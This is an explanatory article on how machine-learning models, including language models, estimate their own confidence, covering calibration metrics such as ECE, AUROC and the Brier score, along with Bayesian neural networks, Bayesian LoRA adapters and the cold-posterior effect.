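# How AI models estimate their own confidence, and how this relates to uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks

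## What does it mean for a model to report its own confidence?

Many machine-learning systems report an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. An image classifier may label a photograph "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence, and a chatbot may answer a history question and add that it is about 80% sure. Operators can use these estimates to decide which answers to accept and which to have a person check. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence usually does more harm than one given with 55%, because people are less likely to check it.

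Researchers obtain a model's confidence estimates in two ways. One is to have the model estimate its own reliability, either by training it to predict its errors or by asking it. The other is to use a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set of weights. Researchers measure its uncertainty by how much the predictions from different sets of weights disagree. Both methods can produce "50%" for largely unrelated reasons.

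### From an input to a probability

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights set how strongly each part of the network influences the next, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi et al., 2021) describes the network as a function f with parameters θ that maps an input x to an output y. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes between x and y, change with each input.

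A classifier's last layer produces one raw score for each possible answer. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 67%, 24% and 9%. The probabilities add up to 100% whatever the input is. Gawlikowski and colleagues give the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird. If "cat" and "dog" are its only outputs, softmax still divides the full 100% between them.

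A high softmax probability does not guarantee a right answer. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) reproduces two test photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet got wrong. It labelled one "typewriter keyboard" with a probability of 83.14% and the other "stone wall" with 87.63%. Gawlikowski and colleagues note that deeper networks in particular tend to put too much probability on their top answer.

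Language models use the same machinery on text. They work in tokens, which USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a plain-English guide for the US Congress, defines as units of text that can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. (Fine-tuning, a term that comes up often, is further training that adapts an existing model to a narrower use by changing its weights.)

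The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Long answers therefore get low probabilities just because they are long. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes the usual correction, which is to take the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens. That turns 0.36 into 0.71. Confidence read from token probabilities in this way is called log-probability confidence, because software normally stores these probabilities as logarithms.

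The number of ways to word an answer also affects the probability a language model gives to any one wording. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer to a quiz question, but the model divides its probability between them and every other wording. A low probability may mean only that the answer has many wordings. For this reason, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) labelled the options of its multiple-choice questions with letters, so that each answer was a single token.

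### Confidence, and when it is introspective

A model's confidence is its estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. Psychologists use the word in much the same way. According to *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*, the leading theory is that human confidence reflects the probability that a decision is correct, but experiments on whether people's reports follow that probability have had mixed results.

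A confidence estimate is introspective when the system that gave the answer also produces the estimate. This usage comes from robotics and does not imply that the system has inner experience. If a separate program grades a chatbot's answers for likely correctness, its grades are confidence estimates but not introspective ones. A model can deliver an introspective estimate in three ways: through an extra output head, a probe on its activations, or words.

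An output head is a small set of extra weights on top of the network that outputs the confidence figure. Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, added one to a language model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. They call the predicted quantity P(IK), for "I know". Its true value is the share of correct answers among many sampled for the same question.

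A probe is a small model, separate from the network, that predicts from the network's activations whether its answer was right. Researchers run the network, record its activations, and train the probe on them without changing the network. The probe in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) is a single formula, p = σ(w·h + b). It multiplies each activation in the list h by a learned weight from the list w, adds up the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ to map the total to the range from 0 to 1. Probes are a borderline case of self-report because an experimenter builds the probe and uses it to read the activations, but all the information comes from the network itself.

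A model can report verbal confidence without any extra components. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows a model a question, the answer options and its earlier answer, then asks it to choose one of ten phrases, ranging from "No chance", for probabilities between 0 and 0.1, to "Almost certain", for 0.9 to 1.

These methods can give different confidence figures for the same answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model's token probabilities can match its real success rate while its verbal confidence does not, or the reverse. A chatbot user sees only the verbal confidence. A claim that a model is "well calibrated" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which confidence signal is meant.

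It is an open question whether any of this amounts to introspection as people have it, and researchers disagree partly about what would count. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) use a comparatively undemanding definition, which requires that a report accurately describe an internal state and that a causal process link the state to the report. They applied this definition to Google's Gemini models. One model wrote a poem about elephants and then said that its creative process included reading the poem aloud several times. The model could not have done this, and Comșa and Shanahan attribute the description to imitation of human writers. Another Gemini model correctly inferred from the style of its own output that its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is, was low. They accept this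 as a minimal case of introspection.

It would fail the stricter standard that Lindsey (2026) sets in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey also requires a report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes, but adds that the state must influence the report inside the network and not through text the model has already written. Finally, the network must represent the state *as* its own before reporting it, which his experiments test only indirectly. He also cautions that the abilities he finds may lack the philosophical significance they have in humans.

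*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for a model's report about itself to count as introspection. The first is privileged access, meaning that the report must depend on information from the model's internal states that the input alone could not supply. The second is second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from representations *about* the model's task-related representations. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of some internal state passes a threshold could be highly accurate without meeting the second condition. The paper concludes that the evidence so far does not establish introspection in this strong sense.

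A confidence estimate could meet Comșa and Shanahan's standard without meeting either of the stricter ones. Kadavath and colleagues raise a version of this concern about their own P(IK) head, which might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether this particular model can answer it.

### Two coins

Suppose a model has to predict one flip of each of two coins. The first is known to be fair. The second is equally likely to be a coin that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands heads 10% of the time. The probability of heads is 50% for the first coin and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% for the second, so a model that predicts "heads" should report the same confidence in both cases.

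Uncertainty about the next toss of a fair coin is aleatoric. It comes from chance in the outcome itself, so more data of the same kind cannot reduce it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses this example, noting that an observer's estimate for the next toss will stay at 50% however many tosses they watch. Uncertainty about the bias of an unknown coin is epistemic. It comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it.

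If the unknown coin lands heads once, the probability that it is the 90% coin rises from 50% to 90%, and the probability of heads on the next flip becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. After a hundred flips, there would be practically no doubt about the bias. But predictions of the next flip would still be wrong about one time in ten, so the unknown coin also carries some aleatoric uncertainty.

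As a purer example of epistemic uncertainty, Hüllermeier and Waegeman ask whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may well assign each meaning a 50% probability, as with a coin toss, but a dictionary removes the doubt entirely.

The distinction may not matter for a bet that has to be placed immediately, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often use this argument to defend working with plain probabilities. It starts to matter when the decision can wait. Watching one flip before betting doesn't help a gambler with the fair coin, but with the unknown coin, betting on whichever side came up raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense draw a similar lesson for language models. When a model lacks knowledge, it makes sense to look something up or train the model further, but when the question itself is ambiguous,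 they recommend that the model abstain.

A Bayesian neural network is designed to represent epistemic uncertainty through its distribution over weights, just as the 50–50 split between two biases represents it for the unknown coin.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the coins suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modeling convention because the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the type of model and the information it receives. Measuring the speed and spin of each toss, for example, might make even a fair coin partly predictable. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes of data points that overlap when a model sees one measurement of each point but separate cleanly when it sees two. The words "of the same kind" therefore matter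 in the definition of aleatoric uncertainty, because a different kind of data may reduce uncertainty that more of the same data would not.

### How to score a confidence estimate

A single confidence figure is hard to check. If a model gives 70% confidence to an answer that is wrong, the figure may still have been reasonable. Researchers therefore score confidence over many answers. For each answer, they need only the confidence figure and whether the answer was correct.

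A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right, and the same holds at every other level. Calibration therefore depends on which set of answers is measured. Take the unknown coin again, and suppose the prediction is always "heads" with 50% confidence. If we draw a new coin for each flip, the prediction is right half the time and is perfectly calibrated. If we use the same coin for every flip, the prediction is right either 90% or 10% of the time, so the 50% confidence is off by 40 percentage points.

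Calibration is only one property of a good confidence estimate. For example, two models might answer the same ten questions and get the same seven right. Model A assigns 70% confidence to every answer, while Model B assigns 95% to the seven right answers and 85% to the three wrong ones.

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. A perfect score is 0. All of Model A's answers fall into one bin, with an average confidence of 70% and 70% of them right, so its ECE is 0. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width. With those bins, Model B's right answers fall into one bin, with a gap of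 0.05, and its wrong answers fall into another, with a gap of 0.85. Its ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29, which is poor.

Yet Model B's confidence figures can be used to find all the errors, while Model A's are useless for this. The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination, and the standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half. Model A gives both answers the same confidence in every pair, so it gets 0.5, the score expected by chance. Model B gets 1 because the right answer has the higher confidence in all 21 possible pairs.

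The Brier score depends on both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Model A scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and Model B scores 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.85² ≈ 0.22.

| | Confidence on the 7 right answers | Confidence on the 3 wrong answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
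|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Model B | 95% | 85% | 0.29 | 1 | 0.22 |

The two models have nearly equal Brier scores for opposite reasons. The score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part, which measures how mixed the right and wrong answers remain at each level of confidence. Model A's 0.21 is all refinement, and Model B's 0.22 is all calibration. Model B is therefore much easier to repair. Someone with a record of its past answers could relabel 95% as "right" and 85% as "wrong", which would make every measure perfect on these ten questions. No relabeling can help Model A, because it gives every answer the same figure. An estimator can thus be well calibrated on average and still fail to tell successes from failures, which *CALIBER* (2026) cites as a reason for reporting AUROC alongside the other two measures.

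Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration because it doesn't depend on the actual confidence values. Model B is a partial counterexample. Sending every answer below 90% confidence to a human would catch all its mistakes, although finding the right threshold requires some answers whose correctness is already known. But a user who took the model's 85% at face value would be wrong every time.

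The Brier score has another attraction, which is that it rewards honesty. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence c. The expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

= (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

and since only the squared term depends on c, the score is smallest at c = p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. In the definition that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give, a rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by issuing the true distribution, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper.

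Some penalties that look sensible are not proper. Without the squares, the expected penalty becomes p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c, where p is the true probability and c is the reported confidence. At p = 0.7, an honest report of 70% then receives an average penalty of 0.42, while a report of 100% receives only 0.30, so a model can lower its penalty by exaggerating. The logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, is also proper. Both the Brier score and the logarithmic score are used outside machine learning. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open scores its participants with the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

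The leftover term p(1 − p) remains in the expected score even when the forecaster reports honestly. For the fair coin it is 0.25, and no forecaster can do better on average without more information about the toss. On the unknown coin, a forecaster who reports 50% also scores 0.25, but one who has learned the bias averages 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

ECE has no such protection against gaming, because a model can bring it to zero by reporting its overall success rate on every question, as Model A does. ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. With five bins instead of ten, all of Model B's answers are in the 80% to 100% bin, and its ECE falls from 0.29 to 0.22. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each. With only ten answers, each bin would hold one answer, and Model A's ECE would rise from 0 to 0.42. Real tests use far more answers, which makes the distortion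 much smaller, but ECEs from papers with different binning are still not strictly comparable.

All of these measures require marking each answer right or wrong. This is easy for multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems with a known solution and code that has to pass a test. It is much harder for an essay or a page of medical advice, where several answers may be acceptable and an answer may be only partly true.

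Developers seldom publish calibration results, even where answers are easy to mark. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each covers dozens of benchmarks, but none gives a calibration figure. The technical report for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 did include one.

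## How does a Bayesian neural network get its uncertainty?

Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights, although many other settings would fit the training examples about as well. These settings can give very different predictions for inputs unlike those examples. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of all these settings, giving more influence to those that are more probable given the data. Gillis and Trappenberg credit MacKay (1992) and Neal (1995) with first developing this approach.

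### From prior to prediction

Before training, the designer chooses a prior, p(θ), which is a probability distribution over possible settings θ of the network's weights. The usual choice is a Gaussian (bell curve) centered on zero for each weight.

Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the training data D to give the posterior:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) × p(θ) / p(D)

The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to the correct answers in the training data. It shifts probability toward the weights that fit the data well. The denominator p(D) is a constant that makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

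To predict the answer y for a new input x, the network averages over every weight setting in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The result is called the posterior predictive. In the unknown coin example, the two possible biases correspond to weight settings. The 50–50 split between them is the prior, the 90–10 split after one head is the posterior, and the resulting 82% chance of heads on the next flip is the posterior predictive.

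This calculation takes one line with two weight settings, but for a neural network the integral has no exact formula, and there are too many settings to try them all. A toy network with 100 weights and ten possible values for each would have 10^100 settings, and real networks have millions or billions of weights. The constant p(D) is itself an average over all settings, so nobody can calculate the exact posterior probability of even one of them. Kirsch's lecture *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* (2024) adds that drawing random samples from the posterior is possible but slow and takes a lot of computation. In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average over a modest number of sampled weight settings, and the methods differ mainly in how they get those samples.

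### Four approximations and their costs

**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo** (HMC) comes closest to the true posterior. It treats the current weight setting as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape where more probable settings are lower. In each round, the algorithm gives the particle a random push, follows its path in many small steps, and proposes the end point as the next sample. An accept-or-reject test then corrects for the errors from the finite steps. If the algorithm runs long enough, its samples follow the true posterior.

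Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) requires an enormous amount of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used 512 of Google's specialized AI chips to run HMC on a small image classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Each sample took about 70,000 steps, and each step required a pass through the whole training set. The full run needed as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. They present HMC as a reference for judging less computationally demanding methods and don't recommend it for practical use. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a related method that needs less computation, takes ordinary training steps on small batches of data and adds random noise to each step. It omits HMC's accept-or-reject test, so its samples are biased.

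**Variational inference** turns the problem into ordinary training. The designer picks a simple family of distributions, q(θ), and the algorithm looks for the member closest to the posterior. In the most common version, called mean-field, each weight has its own independent bell curve with a learned mean μ and spread σ. The algorithm cannot measure the distance to an unknown posterior directly, but it gets the same result by maximizing

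average over q of log p(D | θ) − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ))

The first term rewards weight settings that fit the data. The second term penalizes q for differing from the prior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. During training, the algorithm draws each weight as μ + σε, where ε is random noise, so that it can adjust μ and σ by gradient descent.

Mean-field variational inference doubles the number of learned parameters. It also cannot represent the full posterior of a neural network, because a set of independent bell curves has a single peak, while the posterior has many regions of high probability.

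**Monte Carlo dropout** reuses dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network to reduce overfitting. Engineers normally disable dropout after training. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the same input through the network perhaps 30 times, and averaging the results. Each run uses a different random part of the network, which amounts to drawing a new weight setting. Mathematically, this is variational inference with a very restricted approximating distribution q.

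The method needs no extra parameters, but 30 runs take 30 times as much computation as one. How much the runs disagree also depends on the dropout rate, which an engineer usually sets by hand. *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* warns that the method may underestimate uncertainty.

**The Laplace approximation** starts from a trained network. It takes the final weights as the peak of the posterior, measures how steeply the posterior falls away in each direction, and fits a matching bell curve. If changing a weight hardly affects the fit to the data, the curve is wide for that weight, and sampled values of that weight vary a lot.

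The Laplace approximation adds little training time, but the matrix that describes the curvature has an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. Practical versions therefore simplify the matrix or apply the method only to the last layer. Like mean-field variational inference, the Laplace approximation covers only one peak.

### Deep ensembles, and whether they are Bayesian

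A deep ensemble is a simpler alternative. Engineers train several copies of a network from different random starting weights and average their predictions. Five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one, and five times as much storage.

Many researchers regard ensembles as a non-Bayesian rival to the methods above. Training an ensemble doesn't require specifying a prior, and the training runs aren't guaranteed to reach different regions of the posterior in proportion to each region's probability. Each network also represents a single setting of the weights, with no spread around it.

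Izmailov and colleagues argue that ensembles deserve the label "Bayesian" more than some methods that already have it. On CIFAR-10, they compared the predictions of HMC with those of methods that need less computation. "Agreement" in the table is the share of test images for which the method and HMC give the same top answer. "Distance" is the average share of probability that would have to move between classes to make the two predictions equal. The HMC row compares one HMC run with two others.

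| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Distance from HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble (50 networks) | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |

The ensemble is about as close to HMC as SGLD is, and clearly closer than variational inference. Ensembles do not qualify as Bayesian if the term describes how a method is derived, but they have a better claim to it than variational inference if it describes how well a method approximates the posterior predictive. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) takes a pragmatic position, using the distribution of networks that training happens to produce and requiring only that training respond to new data in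 an approximately Bayesian way.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

The posterior predictive is 50% for both the fair coin and the unknown coin, so the average alone cannot distinguish them. The individual predictions behind the average can. Researchers usually compare them using entropy, which measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. For a coin with probability p of heads, the entropy in bits is

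H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at 50%, 0.469 bits at 90% or 10%, and 0 when the outcome is certain. The standard decomposition is

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + mutual information

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy on the right is the aleatoric part, which would remain if the correct weights were known. The mutual information is the epistemic part, and it measures how much the individual predictions disagree.

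Suppose five networks all give the fair coin a 50% chance of heads. Their average prediction is also 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's prediction has an entropy of 1 bit too, so the mutual information is 0.

For the unknown coin, suppose half the networks give heads a 90% probability and the other half give it 10%. The average is again 50%, so the total uncertainty is again 1 bit. But each prediction has an entropy of 0.469 bits, which leaves 0.531 bits of epistemic uncertainty.

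| | Average prediction | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Unknown coin | 50% | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Unknown coin after one head | 82% | 0.680 bits | 0.469 bits | 0.211 bits |

The 0.531 bits is also the amount by which the first flip reduces uncertainty about the coin's bias. Before the flip, that uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterward, whichever way the coin lands, one bias has a probability of 90%, which leaves 0.469 bits. For any Bayesian neural network, mutual information is the amount by which one more observation is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights, so researchers also use it to choose what data to collect.

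The same contrast appears with more than two possible answers. *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* gives two examples with three classes. In both, the top answer has a confidence of about 34%, and the total uncertainty is almost identical, at 1.099 and 1.098 (using natural logarithms). But the epistemic part is 0.016 in one and 1.084 in the other.

### Bayesian adapters for language models

Running these methods on all the weights of a large language model is too expensive. Researchers therefore apply them to a small add-on that engineers already use for fine-tuning, called low-rank adaptation or LoRA. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction to it, the product of a tall, thin matrix B and a short, wide matrix A:

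new weights = W + BA

The shorter dimension of each LoRA matrix is its rank, often about 8. A weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries, but a rank-8 correction needs only 64,000. Even so, *C-LoRA* (Rahmati, Jantre and colleagues, 2025) describes Monte Carlo sampling as too computationally demanding for the millions of LoRA weights in a full model, so most methods use approximations that need less computation.

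Laplace-LoRA fits a bell curve around the adapter's weights after fine-tuning. BLoB (Bayesian LoRA by backpropagation) uses mean-field variational inference on A and leaves B fixed. C-LoRA puts a small matrix between B and A, and an extra network sets that matrix's mean and spread for each input. Rahmati and colleagues designed C-LoRA to capture aleatoric uncertainty, which they think earlier adapters neglected.

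Two papers reduce the number of random quantities further. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) generates A and B from much smaller random matrices and learns the distribution of those. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) keeps A and B fixed and randomly switches each of the adapter's rank components on or off. This method, DALorRA, resembles dropout, except that it learns a separate probability for each component. It adds only 520 parameters to a model with 8 billion.

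Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B, and Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on the same six sets of reasoning questions. The table averages their results over the six sets, with expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points. The ensemble in the first pair of columns is made of snapshots from a single training run, while the one in the second pair is a deep ensemble.

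| Method | Accuracy, Llama 2 | ECE, Llama 2 | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 | ECE, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 75.9% | 18.0 | 85.1% | 12.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 75.6% | 17.3 | 85.2% | 11.2 |
| Ensemble | 75.7% | 15.2 | 85.8% | 10.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 75.7% | 6.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Laplace-LoRA | 76.1% | 4.8 | 84.5% | 5.5 |
| BLoB | 77.6% | 5.1 | 84.5% | 4.7 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 78.0% | 5.0 | not tested | not tested |
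| DALorRA | not tested | not tested | 85.1% | 4.1 |

The Bayesian adapters reduce expected calibration error (ECE) by more than half compared with ordinary LoRA, with little or no loss of accuracy. Dropout and ensembles help much less, although the deep ensemble has the highest accuracy on Llama 3.1. The differences among the Bayesian adapters are small. Lin and colleagues highlight an 84% reduction in ECE, from 30.8 to 4.9, but this is their best result on a single set of questions. Averaged over all six sets, the older Laplace method does slightly better than theirs.

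Temperature scaling is the most informative comparison because it isn't Bayesian. It divides all of the model's raw scores by one number, chosen after training to better match the model's confidence to its accuracy. That alone reduces the error from 18.0 to 6.4, so most of the improvement on familiar questions does not require a distribution over weights.

The Bayesian adapters have a somewhat larger advantage on unfamiliar questions. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned models on elementary science questions and tested them on computer science, engineering, law and health. Averaged over the four subjects, the ECE was 35.5 for ordinary LoRA, 18.2 with temperature scaling, 17.2 with Laplace-LoRA and 15.2 with Bayesian-LoRA. But on engineering, Bayesian-LoRA did worse than both temperature scaling and Laplace-LoRA.

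The method also worked on larger models. On competition mathematics problems, it reduced the ECE of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B from 12.2 to 5.8 and raised accuracy from 49.8% to 51.1%. Dropout lowered the ECE only to 11.9. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, the method reduced ECE from 9.0 to 6.3 and barely changed accuracy.

Training a Bayesian adapter takes little or no extra time, and most of the added computing time comes when the model answers questions. Bayesian-LoRA takes 1.23 times as long to train as ordinary LoRA and, with the four samples that Lin and colleagues used in their accuracy tests, 2.8 times as long to run. By their figures, a three-network ensemble needs about three times the training time, memory and running time of ordinary LoRA, and dropout takes about four times as long to train and run. DALorRA trains in 60% to 72% of the time of ordinary LoRA, but with ten samples per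 question it takes six to eight times as long to run.

These tests mostly score the averaged prediction, so they show that averaging reduces overconfidence but not whether the epistemic part of the uncertainty is correct. Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing this with TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that models answer in their own words. They measured confidence by how often answers from different sampled adapters matched. DALorRA and BLoB both had an AUROC of 0.82, and C-LoRA had 0.78, so disagreement among the samples helps identify wrong answers.

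### The prior, and the gap to full sampling

*Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* proves that averaging predictions over the possible weight settings gives the lowest expected error, provided that some setting matches the process that produced the data and that the prior reflects the designers' beliefs about that setting. If either condition fails, the network can be confidently wrong. The second condition is difficult to meet because hardly anyone has beliefs about an individual weight, and designers tend to choose bell-curve priors for convenience.

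Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of prior matters less than critics feared. They varied the prior's width widely, and every version outperformed ordinary training. With three differently shaped priors, accuracy at classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative stayed between 86.3% and 86.9%. They conclude that the network's architecture affects which functions the network favors more than the prior over weights does.

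They also offer an explanation similar to the unknown coin example. A wide prior tends to produce networks that are individually overconfident, but averaging their predictions can still give well-calibrated probabilities. For some test images, the probability assigned to the correct answer switched between near 1 and near 0 across successive HMC samples.

Approximations that need less computation can give different predictions from full sampling with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). The top predictions from variational inference and HMC differ for 11% of CIFAR-10 images, although those from two HMC runs also differ for 6%. A poor result from such an approximation may therefore come from the approximation rather than the Bayesian approach.

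But when Izmailov and colleagues corrupted the test images with noise, blur and similar damage, HMC's accuracy fell to 70.9%, below that of the ensemble and slightly below that of a single ordinary network. Methods that approximate the posterior less faithfully were more accurate. Yet researchers often recommend Bayesian methods specifically for data that differ from the training set, as these images did.

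Methods that use less computation can also fail to detect uncertainty. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) tested such methods on artificial data with known true probabilities. Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout were well calibrated, but their uncertainty did not reliably increase for inputs far from the training data, where a model has the least evidence.

### Cold posteriors

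In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) raised a more basic objection, finding that the correct posterior predicted worse than a single ordinary network. Predictions improved when they deliberately distorted the posterior by raising it to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature. T = 1 leaves the posterior unchanged, and lower values concentrate the probability on the best-fitting weight settings. On CIFAR-10, accuracy improved markedly once T was below 1/10, and calibration improved too. On the film reviews, the best results came at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

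A temperature of 1/10 amounts to counting every training example ten times. In the unknown coin example, the correct posterior after one head gives the 90% coin a probability of 90%. At T = 1/2, that head counts twice, and the probability rises to 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²), or about 99%. Epistemic uncertainty then falls from 0.211 bits to about 0.03, even though the coin has been flipped only once. A cold posterior may predict better, but its epistemic uncertainty no longer reflects how much data the network was trained on.

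Wenzel and colleagues considered whether their sampling method, the prior or the likelihood caused the cold-posterior effect. In one check, they generated artificial data directly from the prior, so that the network's assumptions were true. The effect disappeared, and T = 1 worked best. This suggests that wrong assumptions cause the effect on real data.

Izmailov and colleagues attribute the effect to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images, such as mirrored or cropped ones. When they turned augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' code, the effect disappeared. In their own HMC experiment on film reviews, T = 1 gave better accuracy than any other temperature they tried. They point out that augmentation gives the network more data than the posterior formula accounts for, so some cooling may be reasonable when augmentation is used.

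Data augmentation is one of several possible causes of the cold posterior effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of the three factors in its title separately. Curation means leaving ambiguous examples out of a dataset, which makes the remaining labels more reliable than the model assumes. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), curation can explain only part of the effect.

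Zhang, Wu, Ortega and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation that could cover all of these causes. In *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, they prove that cooling helps only when the posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the training data less closely than it should. Wrong assumptions about the prior or the data produce a cold-posterior effect only if they lead to underfitting. On this view, lowering the temperature is a legitimate way to correct a badly specified model, and the effect doesn't show that Bayesian averaging is at fault. However, the network's epistemic uncertainty then depends partly on a temperature that someone has tuned for accuracy.

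### Epistemic uncertainty in large models

Kirsch describes a problem that could become worse as models grow. Suppose a researcher has many networks for the unknown coin, half predicting heads with 90% probability and half with 10%. These networks disagree strongly, but if the researcher sorts them into large random groups and averages the predictions in each group, every group gives about 50%. Because the groups agree, the measured epistemic uncertainty falls to almost zero, which makes the unknown coin look like the fair one.

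Kirsch proves that this happens to any ensemble of ensembles as the groups grow. The disagreement still exists, but only within the groups, so comparing the groups cannot detect it. He confirmed the effect with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. As he combined them into larger groups, mutual information shrank and became slightly worse at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, which the networks had not seen in training.

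He suspects that something similar happens inside a single large network. A wide layer adds up the contributions of many units, which may work like averaging over many small networks. Several large networks would then behave like several large groups and agree with each other even when there is little evidence. In ensembles of ten networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, wider networks had lower mutual information but about the same accuracy. Mutual information fell both for digits and for pictures of clothing, which the networks had not been trained on.

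Kirsch looked for hidden disagreement in one wide network by searching for ten subsets of its weights that could each recognize digits. These subsets disagreed with each other almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width did. This result fits his explanation, though he says it is not proof. Another possible explanation is the mathematical result that, under certain conditions, very wide networks all learn the same function whatever their starting weights.

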